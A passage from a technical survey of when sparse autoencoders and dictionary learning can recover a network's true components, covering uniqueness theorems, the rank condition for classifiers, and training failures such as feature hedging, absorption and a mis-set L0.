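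k × (N choose k)²

k-sparse codes with the following property. If any other dictionary with N atoms reproduces all the resulting activations exactly, using k-sparse codes of its own, it equals the true dictionary up to permutation and scaling, and so do its codes. Here (N choose k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms out of N. The other dictionary doesn't have to satisfy the spark condition, so the result applies to whatever a training method produces, provided that its reconstruction is perfect and its codes are sparse enough.

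For k = 1, N activations are enough if each true atom produces one of them by itself. The learned dictionary has to reproduce each activation with one atom, so it must contain an atom along the same line as each true atom. One learned atom can't match two true atoms, because those two would then lie along the same line and the spark would be 2. So the N learned atoms match the N true ones one to one.

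For larger k, Hillar and Sommer use k × (N choose k) codes for each combination of k true atoms. The learned dictionary has only (N choose k) combinations of k atoms, so at least k of the resulting activations must share one. If the strengths in the codes vary suitably, those k activations determine the k-dimensional space they lie in, so the true and learned combinations span the same space. Intersecting such spaces isolates the atoms. For example, the plane containing atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane containing atoms 1 and 3 only along atom 1.

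Hillar and Sommer also give a smaller count for random data. If k + 1 codes with random strengths are drawn for every combination, (k + 1) × (N choose k) samples are enough with probability one. Both counts grow very fast:

| Atoms | Active | Combinations | Constructed codes | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 45 | 4,050 | 135 |
| 100 | 5 | 75 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 450 million |
| 24,576 | 32 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 4 × 10²¹¹ | 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ |

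No collection of text is nearly as large as the last row requires, so the theorem can't certify a dictionary learned from a real language model, even if the model meets every other condition. Recovery may still be possible, because the counts are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer say that computer experiments succeed with less data.

A toy experiment by Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, fits the middle row. They drew 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions, activated five at a time and trained autoencoders on 100,000 samples, less than a four-thousandth of the smaller count. After one-to-one matching, an ordinary autoencoder's atoms had an average cosine of only 0.479 with the true atoms. A version that forces the latents into a fixed order reached 0.814 on the same data, so a shortage of samples can't explain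 all of the ordinary version's failure. Neither version reconstructed the data perfectly, so the result is consistent with the theorem, but it shows that training can fail to reach a unique solution even when one exists.

### Noise, missing combinations and the wrong width

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxes most of these conditions, starting with perfect reconstruction. If the learned dictionary reproduces every noise-free activation to within ε, each true atom is within Cε of a learned one after reordering and rescaling. The constant C depends on the true dictionary and codes, and the result holds only when ε is below a threshold that shrinks as C grows. C is large when different combinations of atoms span nearly overlapping spaces, and it is infeasible to compute in general.

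They also show that the data need not contain every combination of atoms. A smaller family of combinations is enough if every atom appears equally often and is the only atom shared by all the combinations that include it. For example, if 16 atoms are arranged in a four-by-four grid, the rows and columns form such a family, because each atom is the only one in both its row and its column. This takes 8 combinations instead of all 1,820 four-atom combinations, and 43,688 samples instead of 13 million.

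The number of combinations needed can therefore grow slowly with the size of the dictionary, but the number of samples needed for each may not. The proof has to allow for every combination the learned dictionary could use, so each of the 8 combinations needs more than 5,460 samples. A practical amount of data is enough if k stays fixed as the dictionary grows, or if the learned codes also use a limited number of combinations. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations with small families, recovery became almost certain with a small fraction of the samples the proof requires.

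The learned dictionary may also be too wide. Let N̂ be its width, and let r be the number of combinations in the family that contain a given atom. Then the learned dictionary contains at least

N − (r − 1)(N̂ − N)

of the true atoms, to within the noise, as long as N̂ is less than Nr/(r − 1). In the grid r is 2, so a dictionary with 18 atoms instead of 16 must contain at least 14 of the true ones, given somewhat more samples. The guarantee fades as the width grows and is gone at 32. If the dictionary is too narrow, it can't reproduce the data to the required accuracy at all.

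Atoms can be recoverable even when the spark condition fails. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with six atoms in five dimensions. Five are perpendicular, and the sixth is the sum of the first, third and fifth. Those four are linearly dependent, so the spark is 4, but the spark condition requires at least 5 for two-sparse codes. Now suppose atoms occur together only when they are neighbours in a ring, so 1 occurs with 2, 2 with 3, and so on up to 6 with 1. No two of these pairs together contain all four dependent atoms, and this is enough to recover the dictionary. The codes remain ambiguous if strengths can be negative, because the sixth atom minus the fifth equals the first plus the third.

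This matters for concepts that share a plane. If a model had a separate direction for each day of the week, all in one plane, any three would be linearly dependent, so the spark would be at most 3. But few words refer to several days at once. If each combination contains at most one day, two combinations together contain at most two, and their directions are independent unless they are opposite. The days could then still be recoverable as separate atoms, provided that the rest of the dictionary meets the conditions.

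### What the assumptions mean for a language model

Neither paper tests these conditions on a language model, so we have to judge how plausible they are from what is known about language and trained networks.

Exact sparsity means that at most k components are active on every input and nothing else contributes to the activation. This k is a maximum, whereas L0 is an average. A model with 32 active components on a typical word might have 70 on a few words, which would exceed the limit of 57 in the earlier table. Garfinkle and Hillar extend their theorem to learned dictionaries that minimise the average number of active atoms, but each true code must still have at most k active atoms.

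The other components are probably not all exactly zero. Weak components can count as noise, but ε must bound that noise on every input, so a single word on which many weak components add up could exceed the threshold. Approximate sparsity is plausible for a language model, but a uniform bound on the remainder is much less plausible.

Varied co-occurrence is harder to defend. Hillar and Sommer's version requires every combination of k components, including unlikely ones such as Python syntax, medieval Portuguese and a soup recipe. The weaker version requires only that no component always brings another with it, but even this fails in language. If a model represents "dog" and "dachshund" as separate components, with directions d₁ and d₂, the first is presumably active whenever the second is. An activation 3d₁ + d₂ can also be written as 2d₁ + (d₁ + d₂), so a dictionary with d₁ + d₂ in place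 of d₂ fits the data with the same number of active atoms. If "dog" is always the stronger of the two, the codes also stay non-negative, so no amount of such data can show which dictionary is right.

Hierarchies like this are common in language. The theorem as stated requires the condition to hold for every component, so it doesn't apply to a model with even one such pair. The other components may still be recoverable, but this theorem no longer guarantees it. The assumption is reasonable for pairs that occur apart often enough, such as "dog" and "Tuesday".

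Bounded size means that the learned dictionary has as many atoms as there are components, N, or not many more. Some bound is essential, because a dictionary with one atom for every activation in the data would reconstruct all of it with one-sparse codes without explaining anything. When k is at least 2, every atom has to appear in at least two combinations, so the guarantee ends before the dictionary reaches 2N atoms. If a researcher trains dictionaries with 16,000, 65,000 and a million latents on the same layer, at most one of them can be within that range. Nobody knows N for a real model, and if Leask is right that the proper width depends on the task, there may be no single N.

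## Check whether the network's own representation keeps the components: the rank condition

A dictionary can recover the true components only if the activations are weighted sums of them. The network's input usually isn't such a sum, because an image or a sentence mixes its components nonlinearly. The network's layers have to undo this mixing before an autoencoder can find the components. Whether they do depends on the task the network learns and on the number of dimensions in the layer.

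### Why independence is not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for hidden components by finding quantities that vary independently of each other. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that when the mixing is linear, the data determine the components up to order and scale, provided that the components are independent and non-Gaussian and there are as many measurements as components. But if the mixing function can be any function, linear or not, there are always infinitely many solutions, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*.

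For example, if we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height, the percentiles have the same distribution at every height. They are therefore independent of height, and together with height they determine weight, so height qualifies as an independent component. But we could equally have kept weight and replaced height with its percentile among people of the same weight, and then weight would qualify. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd, since any observed variable can count as a component.

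One solution is to restrict the mixing function, but it is easy to restrict it too much. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti prove that if the function's Jacobian (the matrix of its partial derivatives) is orthogonal everywhere, the function must be linear.

Knowing which segment of the data each observation came from, such as the day it was recorded, also helps recover the true components if their distributions differ between segments while the mixing stays the same. Subtracting an observation's log-density in one segment from its log-density in another cancels the terms involving the mixing function's slopes, leaving a linear equation between functions of the true components and functions of the learned ones. One can solve these equations if there are more segments than components and the segments vary enough to give a matrix of full rank. A class label can replace the segment number, so a network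 that learns from labels has information that plain ICA lacks.

### What training on labels preserves

Zhou and Klindt work out what a classifier's activations must contain. Let z list the strengths of N components, and let h(z) be the m activations that the network computes from the resulting input. They assume that the true label probabilities are

p(y|z) = softmax(W*z)

The network predicts softmax(Uh(z)), where U is its readout, the final matrix of weights. Softmax exponentiates the classes' scores, or logits, and divides each result by the sum of the results. In a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). W* has a row for each class and a column for each component.

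The number that matters is the effective dimension n′, the rank of W* after centring, which means subtracting the average row from every row. Here is a case with three components and three classes:

| Class | Row of W* | Centred row | Logit for z = (2, 1, 0) | Logit for z = (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 2) | (0.67, −0.33, 0.33) | 2 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1, 2) | (−0.33, 0.67, 0.33) | 1 | 2 |
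| C | (0, 0, 1) | (−0.33, −0.33, −0.67) | 0 | 1 |

The two inputs have different logits but the same probabilities, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same row to every row of W* adds the same number to every logit, so it doesn't change the probabilities. The differences here are z₁ + z₃ (A minus C) and z₂ + z₃ (B minus C), so the labels depend on only two combinations of the three components. Centring the matrix removes a combination that has no effect on the labels, which lowers the rank from 3 to the correct value of 2.

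Zhou and Klindt prove that if m is at least n′, every network that minimises the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers, satisfies

h(z) = Az + ν(z)

where A is a matrix of rank n′ and ν(z) is a part to which the readout gives no weight. In the example, a network with two activations must compute z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃, or an invertible linear mixture of them. With three activations it has a dimension to spare, which could hold z₃², noise or nothing.

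The proof is short. The cross-entropy is a fixed amount plus the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is zero only when they match. A network with at least n′ activations can match them exactly, so every optimal network does. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two classes' probabilities then gives, for every pair of classes,

(u_A − u_C) · h(z) = (w_A − w_C) · z

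where u and w are rows of U and W*. The right side is linear in z, so the left side must be too. These equations fix the part of h(z) that affects the probabilities and leave the rest free. The readout U has to be centred as well, or a network could add sin z₃ to all three logits without changing its predictions.

The guarantee covers only what the labels depend on. A classifier with ten classes has an effective dimension of at most nine, because the centred rows sum to zero. Training need not preserve more than nine combinations of components in the last layer, even if that layer has 2,000 units. Others may survive, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them to.

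### When the layer is too narrow

If m is smaller than n′, the network can't match the true probabilities, and Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoder is then nonlinear, except in special cases. Suppose a linear encoder Az were the best. Because m is smaller than n′, A must map some direction to zero, and along that direction the network always predicts equal probabilities, even though the true ones vary. Small nonlinear adjustments to the activations along that direction would reduce the loss unless the readout gave every class the same weights. But that readout would predict equal probabilities for every input, and a suitable linear encoder does better.

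To test the threshold, Zhou and Klindt set n′ to 8, with eight components and 64 classes, and trained encoders with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 outputs. They compared a linear encoder with a nonlinear network of three hidden layers, using three distributions of strengths and ten random seeds for each setting. The nonlinear encoder always reached a lower KL divergence with fewer than 8 outputs. With 8 or 10 outputs, the divergence was close to zero for both encoders.

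The threshold matches the theory's prediction, but the experiment gave both encoders the component strengths directly, so neither had to undo any nonlinear mixing. The experiment also compares how well the encoders predict, which doesn't show what form the better encoder's activations take.

The theorem does not cover sparse components, the case of most interest for sparse autoencoders. It requires the possible strengths to fill some region of N-dimensional space, but k-sparse strengths lie on a collection of k-dimensional planes, which have no volume in that space if k is less than N. Whether a layer narrower than n′ must distort sparse components remains open.

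### Single components when there is room for all of them

Even a perfectly linear encoder may mix the components. Zhou and Klindt describe two situations in which the components can be separated. In one, the layer has as many activations as components and the labels depend on all the components, so m = N = n′. Strengths and activations are also non-negative, and the trained network has the least energy (the smallest average squared activation) among the networks with the lowest loss.

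Non-negativity rules out negative entries in A, because a component that is active alone must produce non-negative activations. It still allows mixtures such as z₁ + z₂, which the energy penalty removes. If two independent strengths have exponential distributions with mean 1, a neuron that responds only to z₁ has variance 1 and an average square of 2. A neuron that computes 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂ also has variance 1, but its mean is 1.41, so its average square is 3. Mixing therefore uses 50% more energy for the same variance. The theorem holds the variance within classes fixed, since otherwise a network could reduce its energy by shrinking its activations and enlarging its readout.

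Khemakhem and colleagues obtained a similar result without an energy penalty, by requiring that the network be able to produce every non-negative list of activations. An invertible matrix that maps the set of non-negative lists onto itself can only reorder and rescale the entries. The pair (z₁ + z₂, z₂) doesn't meet the requirement because its first entry is never smaller than its second.

In practice the penalty takes the form of weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Zhou and Klindt trained networks with ReLU outputs on five components behind a nonlinear mixing, with 100 classes. They scored them with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between true and learned components after the best one-to-one matching:

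| Weight decay | Runs that reached an MCC of 0.90 | Median final MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 |

They then relaxed the assumptions one at a time, with weight decay at 0.03. Replacing the ReLU with a linear output lowered the average MCC only slightly, from 0.994 to 0.968. Allowing signed components lowered it much more, to 0.770 when each strength had a 10% chance of a flipped sign and to 0.049 when the chance was 50%. Moderate correlation between components did little harm, but replacing the exponential distribution with a log-normal one lowered the MCC to 0.668. So in this setup, non-negative components matter much more than non-negative activations.

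This route could explain why some neurons respond to a single concept. It doesn't apply to superposition, because it needs one activation for every component.

### Single components in superposition

In Zhou and Klindt's other situation there are more components than activations, but only a few are active at once. The labels depend on the components through a measurement matrix A*, which compresses N strengths into n′ combinations. In the three-class example it is

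A* = [1 0 1; 0 1 1]

with one row for each combination. If m is at least n′, the learned matrix A maps exactly the same lists of strengths to zero as A* does. When Az = 0, the network predicts equal probabilities, so the true ones must be equal too, which requires A*z = 0. Since both matrices have rank n′, neither can map anything to zero that the other doesn't.

A therefore has the same spark as A*, and if that spark exceeds 2k, no two k-sparse vectors z produce the same activations. In the example the spark is 3, because any two columns are independent but the third is the sum of the first two. If only one component is active at a time, two activations are enough to recover all three components. If two can be active, (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) produce the same activations, so they can't be told apart.

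The result applies to Az, without ν(z). If the layer has more than n′ dimensions, the assessor should project the activations onto the readout's row space before training an autoencoder. Otherwise the autoencoder would also have to reconstruct ν(z), which can be nonlinear and need not be sparse.

Zhou and Klindt tested this with 16 components, an effective dimension of 8, eight activations, and one, two or three components active at once. As the KL divergence approached zero, the learned matrix increasingly mapped the same directions to zero as the true one. Ordinary linear regression then recovered only about half of the variance in the components' strengths, as expected with eight measurements of 16 quantities. A sparse search using the learned matrix recovered nearly all of it.

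Dictionary learning, which had to find the matrix as well as the strengths, did worse. Its MCC was about 0.86 with one active component and clearly lower with two or three. With one active component, the data determine every atom, as in the earlier case of k = 1, so the shortfall comes from the method. The experiment is also easier than a real case because the encoder was linear by design. It tests whether training finds the right combinations, but not whether a nonlinear network would become linear.

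Real networks offer only indirect evidence. If two systems have both recovered the true components, the neurons that respond most selectively in one should have close counterparts in the other. Zhou and Klindt compared an automatic interpretability score for each neuron with its highest correlation with any neuron in another system. The two measures were positively related in all 12 comparisons among four vision models, and more weakly among three language models. In recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, with 110 and 58 neurons, the correlations between the two measures were 0.158 (p = 0.099) and 0.135 (p = 0.31), neither statistically significant. The result for artificial networks fits the theory, but a neuron that detects something simple and common would also be easy to interpret and match, whether or not it represents a true component.

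### Earlier results for language models

Before the argument from probability ratios was used for true components, *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) applied it to two trained models. If both models give the same probabilities for every input, and their readouts are varied enough to span the whole layer, an invertible matrix turns one model's final representation into the other's. Spanning a layer with m dimensions requires at least m + 1 classes, and a language model with tens of thousands of tokens has enough.

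Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* that this result concerns whether models agree with each other, not whether they recover the true components. They prove that a network whose activations are constrained to be independent recovers the true components up to order and scale, provided that there are as many prediction tasks as components and the components are independent and non-Gaussian. In practice, they train the network normally and then apply linear ICA to its activations. This approach doesn't require sparsity, but concepts in language are seldom independent.

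Zhou and Klindt in effect replace one of Roeder and colleagues' two models with the true process. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) had already proved linear recovery for components that lie on a sphere, but Zhou and Klindt consider that assumption incompatible with sparsity.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the comparison between models to layers of different widths and to readouts that don't span the whole layer. It defines a model's effective complexity as the number of dimensions that affect its predictions, which corresponds to n′. Two models with the same predictions have the same effective complexity, and their representations are linearly related within those dimensions. Outside them, one representation can be an arbitrary distortion of the other. The directions from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky"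 to "luckiest", for example, may therefore be parallel in one model but not in another with identical predictions.

Nobody knows n′ for text. If a model with 768 dimensions had 24,576 components and each had its own independent effect on the next token, n′ would be 24,576, which is 32 times the model's width, and the rank condition would fail. For the condition to hold, the probabilities of all tokens must depend on at most 768 combinations of components. Marconato and colleagues doubt that any finite width is guaranteed to represent text exactly. One could check whether a model is too narrow by widening only the final layer and retraining. In Zhou and Klindt's experiment, the loss stopped improving once the width reached n′, so a loss that keeps falling as the layer widens would suggest that the layer is still too narrow.

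### How much depends on the assumptions

The most important assumption is that the labels are log-linear. Suppose a seed is most likely to germinate at 20 °C, and its log-odds of germinating fall with the square of the distance from that temperature. To predict germination, a network needs an activation proportional to the squared distance, but it doesn't need to distinguish 15 °C from 25 °C. The theorem still holds if we call the squared distance the component. It therefore guarantees that the network represents whatever variable the log-odds are linear in, which may not be the variable that produced the input.

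The theorem also assumes that training reaches the global optimum, and being close to it may not be enough. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) constructed pairs of models with nearly identical predictions but unrelated representations. A confident classifier gives almost all the probability to one class, so rearranging which classes are neighbours in the representation changes only the probabilities of unlikely classes, which barely affect the loss. But the proof of linearity depends on the ratios between all the probabilities, including the tiny ones. As the researchers enlarged the readout weights, the KL divergence between their two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between the representations, after the best linear alignment, never rose above 0.001.

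They also trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but an aligned correlation of only 0.55. In one model's representation, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other's, between cars and horses. This is weaker evidence about imperfect optimisation than the constructed pairs, because the rank condition may have failed as well. The representations had only two dimensions, and with ten classes n′ could be as high as nine.

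The constructed pairs show that models can have dissimilar representations at a low loss, but other results suggest that ordinary training often avoids this. In Nielsen and colleagues' artificial tasks, wider networks learned more similar representations, and Roeder and colleagues found that similarity increased with model size and the amount of data.

Continuity matters less for the linear result. Zhou and Klindt use it to extend the match between true and predicted probabilities from almost all inputs to all inputs, so without it the encoder would still be linear on almost all inputs. Invertibility is harder to justify for language, because it requires the input to determine every component's strength, and a sentence may be ambiguous. The best prediction is then an average over the possible meanings, and the logarithm of an average of softmax probabilities is generally not linear in the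 components.

These theorems all concern the layer just before the readout, but researchers often train dictionaries on middle layers. Activations there still pass through more nonlinear layers, so the argument from probability ratios no longer applies. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending the results to earlier layers as an open problem. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 2,000 sentences. The models' final-layer representations were much closer to linear transformations of one another than their representations at three earlier layers were.

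## Check whether the training objective favours the true components

Even if the activations determine the true dictionary, training may not find it. A sparse autoencoder minimises a particular loss, with a fixed number of latents and a simple encoder, and a wrong dictionary may have an equal or lower loss than the true one. An assessor can often discover this on paper by comparing the loss of the true dictionary with that of a plausible wrong one.

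### When the true dictionary minimises the loss

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an autoencoder with no biases, no sparsity penalty, and an encoder that is the transpose of its decoder. It proves that the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction error when there are at least as many latents as components, no two true directions have a positive inner product, and the components are so sparse that two are almost never active together.

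As in the first section's example, the ReLU removes the negative overlaps when only one component is active. The code and the reconstruction are then both exact, so no other dictionary can do better.

The last two conditions are very restrictive. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can have no positive inner products with each other, so a layer with 768 units could hold at most 1,536 components. For 99% of the non-empty inputs to contain only one component, each component could be active on at most about one input in 77,000, and 98% of inputs would then contain no components. Dictionaries for language models typically have tens of active latents per word.

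Cui and colleagues show that recovered strengths shrink or vanish when sparsity is lower. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, if the true strengths are (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0). Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the strengths (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce the same activation as the true ones. The encoder causes the rest, since a search for sparse non-negative codes would have found (0.4, 0.2, 0).

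Their remedy is to weight the reconstruction error, giving less weight to dimensions that mix many components. Nobody knows which dimensions those are in a real network, so they use variance as a proxy. On the language model Pythia-160M, this raised an automatic interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. That score measures how well a language model can describe the latents, not whether they recover the true components. Weighting also can't help when the reconstruction error is already zero, because the weighted error is then zero too.

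### Zero error with none of the true atoms

Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents, when there are exactly as many latents as components. For a ReLU with no penalty, this is not true in general. Suppose a two-unit layer has four components, with directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and only one is active at a time. This meets all their conditions. Now rotate the whole dictionary by 45 degrees. If the first component has strength 3, then

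(3, 0) = 2.12 × (0.71, 0.71) + 2.12 × (0.71, −0.71)

The other two latents receive negative inputs and stay off. The reconstruction is exact for any activation and any angle, even though none of the four atoms is a true direction.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) report a training example in which the loss was close to zero even though the learned directions matched none of the four known ones. Their theory, presented in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also covers transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers at once. If only one component is active at a time, the loss is zero exactly when the model reproduces each component correctly on its own. Many combinations of encoder and decoder can do that.

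The ambiguity arises because more latents can fire than there are active components. An L1 penalty would favour the true code, as in the first section's two-dimensional example. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 couldn't use the rotated code, and would need every true direction among its atoms to reach zero error. So these solutions are a reason to distrust low reconstruction error, but they don't show that sparse autoencoders must fail.

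### Stuck at a wrong dictionary

Training can also stop before it reaches the best solution. In an example from Tang and colleagues, two perpendicular components are equally common and never active together, and k = 1. The first latent responds to both components and has the decoder column (0.5, 0.5). The second latent never fires, so it gets no training signal. The squared error is 0.5 for each component, and adjusting the first latent's encoder or decoder alone can't reduce it, although the true dictionary would have no error. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum.

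They state a theorem that such minima exist for every achievable division of the components among the latents, provided at least one latent responds to several components. This is too general, because if one component in the example is twice as common as the other, the equations for a minimum have no solution in which the latent responds to both. Training would keep turning the latent towards the more common component. The result could still be wrong, because the rarer component would have no latent, but the working latent would no longer mix the two.

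One remedy is to restart dead latents in directions that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. Tang and colleagues did this on Llama 3.1 8B and reached a lower final loss, though a lower loss doesn't guarantee better recovery of the true components.

They also propose feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some encoder rows and atoms towards directions known in advance. They tested it on artificial data with 1,000 components in 768 dimensions, about ten of them active at a time, and counted a component as recovered if its similarity to some latent exceeded 0.95. Among components not used as anchors, recovery rose from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK. A ReLU autoencoder recovered none with or without anchoring.

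These modest gains are more credible than a larger one elsewhere in the paper, where an anchored ReLU autoencoder recovers 85.5% of 1,000 components. The average similarity there is only 0.292, but it would have to be at least 0.81 if 85.5% of the similarities exceeded 0.95. The score also compares the true directions with the encoder's rows instead of the decoder's atoms, and an encoder row can work well without pointing along its component.

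The main drawback of anchoring is that it requires already knowing some of the components. For real images, Tang and colleagues used the average activation for each labelled class as a stand-in for a known component. With 30 anchors, the dictionary matched about 24% of the class averages, up from zero. But they used class averages both as anchors and to score the dictionary, so the result doesn't show that the network uses them as components.

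### A training method with a recovery guarantee

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove a positive result about a training algorithm. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most s components with non-negative strengths, and that the components are fixed directions that overlap only slightly. There can be more components than dimensions, and the algorithm doesn't require their number as an input.

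Chen and colleagues' algorithm has no sparsity penalty. Each latent computes a weighted sum of the activation plus a bias, and training adjusts the bias to control how often the latent fires. Lowering the bias makes a latent fire less often, and raising it can make a latent that has almost stopped firing fire more often again. They prove that a simplified version of the algorithm recovers all the components when the data come from their statistical model. In the proof, they start from a wide network with a favourable initialisation and track how the latents' alignment with the components changes during training.

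This guarantee is compatible with the bad solutions above, because a particular algorithm can avoid wrong dictionaries on particular data even though such dictionaries exist and have low loss. Chen and colleagues also ran a practical version of the algorithm, Group Bias Adaptation, on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, where it balanced sparsity and reconstruction error as well as the best existing methods. The guarantee doesn't extend to that experiment, because nobody has shown that a language model's activations follow the statistical model it assumes.

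### Too few latents: feature hedging

If a dictionary has fewer latents than there are components, some components will have no latent of their own. Ideally, each latent would still track only one component. But an autoencoder can often reduce its error by mixing part of a missing component into an existing latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this feature hedging.

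Suppose f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular unit directions. The first component is always active and the second is active half the time, both with strength 1. The autoencoder has one latent and no bias. Let the latent's direction lie at an angle θ from f₁, towards f₂. The error on each input is its squared length minus its squared projection onto the latent's direction, so the average error is

1.5 − ½cos²θ − ½(cos θ + sin θ)²

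| Angle from f₁ | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0° (the true f₁) | 0.50 |
| 15° | 0.28 |
| 32° | 0.19 |
| 45° | 0.25 |
| 90° (the true f₂) | 1.00 |

The error is lowest where tan 2θ = 2, at about 32 degrees. A correct latent has more than twice the error of this mixture, so training will move the latent away from f₁ even if it starts there.

A decoder bias would solve this case, because it could store f₁, which is always present, and leave the latent free to represent f₂ with no error. With a bias, hedging depends on whether the features are correlated. Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent autoencoders on data in which f₁ was active on a quarter of the inputs. The latent learned f₁ correctly when f₂ was independent of it. But when f₂ occurred only with f₁, on a fifth of the inputs where f₁ was active, the latent also included f₂ at about a quarter of the weight of f₁.

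When f₂ was less common in inputs where f₁ was present (10% instead of 20%), the latent included a negative amount of f₂. The bias in effect includes an average amount of f₂, and the latent reduces that amount when it fires. A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing for some positively correlated components, but it did not help when components were negatively correlated or when f₂ occurred only with f₁.

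The obvious remedy is a wider dictionary. In these experiments, an autoencoder with two latents learned both components despite their correlation. To look for hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, trained it further, and measured how far the old atoms moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. If an old latent had included part of a missing component, it should lose that part once the component has its own latent. In one case, the old latent that lost the most to a new latent for CSS style sheets was the one for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link them.

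On the language model Gemma-2-2b, hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it remained detectable at 65,536, the largest width tested. Wider dictionaries require more computation and make feature absorption more likely.

### Parent and child components: feature absorption

Absorption affects components in a hierarchy, such as "dog" and "dachshund", even when the dictionary has room for both. Let f₁ be the direction for "dog" and f₂ the perpendicular direction for whatever distinguishes a dachshund from other dogs. A dachshund activates both with strength 1. Compare the true dictionary with one whose second atom is halfway between the two directions:

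| Input | Active latents with f₁ and f₂ | Active latents with f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Another dog | 1 | 1 |
| Dachshund | 2 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. If one dog in five is a dachshund, the true dictionary needs 1.2 active latents on average and the wrong one needs 1.0. A penalty on the number of active latents therefore favours the wrong dictionary.

The count holds only if the two strengths are always equal. With strengths 3 and 1, both dictionaries need two latents, which is the tie described in Section 3. The L1 penalty then favours the wrong dictionary, because the penalty is 3.41λ for that dictionary and 4λ for the true one.

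To avoid using the extra latent, the "dog" latent has to switch off for dachshunds. Its encoder can do this by using the direction f₁ − f₂, which gives 1 for other dogs and 0 for dachshunds. Its decoder atom is still exactly f₁, so an assessor who compares only atoms would conclude that the dictionary had recovered "dog", even though the latent misses every dachshund. By contrast, hedging distorts the encoder and decoder in about the same way.

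Tang and colleagues explain absorption without relying on a penalty. If the "dog" latent's encoder weights shrink, the breed that activates it most weakly is the first to fall below the threshold, and another latent can take over that breed. This shows that absorption can arise, but the reason training would reward it is that fewer latents are active.

Matryoshka autoencoders counter absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activations on their own. If the "dachshund" latent is not among them, a "dog" latent that ignores dachshunds increases the reconstruction error. But the first few latents form a very narrow dictionary, which increases hedging. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues propose adjusting the weight of each nested dictionary's loss to make the two effects cancel.

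In a toy model with one parent and three children, an autoencoder with a weight of 0.25 on the inner loss learned nearly perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2b, five nested dictionaries, each given about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one, improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary autoencoders and standard Matryoshka autoencoders. The weighting adds another setting to tune, and a single weight can't balance every parent-child pair because the pairs differ in how often their components occur together.

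### The wrong L0

A dictionary can be wide enough and still mix components if too few latents are allowed to fire. This happens in the hedging example if there are two latents but only one can be active at a time, which is below the true L0 of 1.5. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) hold the second latent at f₂ and show that moving the first from f₁ to the halfway direction lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.25. If the second latent can move too, the error falls to zero with the atoms f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2, which is the absorption solution.

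They then trained autoencoders on 50 perpendicular components with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. With the L0 set to 11, the autoencoders recovered the components. With the L0 set to 5, every latent was a mixture of components, yet the mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0. Researchers often rank autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would place the wrong dictionary above the correct one.

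In a smaller test with five components and a true L0 of 2, an autoencoder that started at the true solution moved away from it when its L0 was 1.8. Its latents picked up positive amounts of positively correlated components and negative amounts of negatively correlated ones. When the components were uncorrelated, the latents didn't mix them. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a negative amount of the Harry Potter component if the two are negatively correlated.

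Setting the L0 too high also produced mixtures, but many latents remained correct. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11 during training, the autoencoder still found the components, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. So if the right value is unknown, it is safer to start too high.

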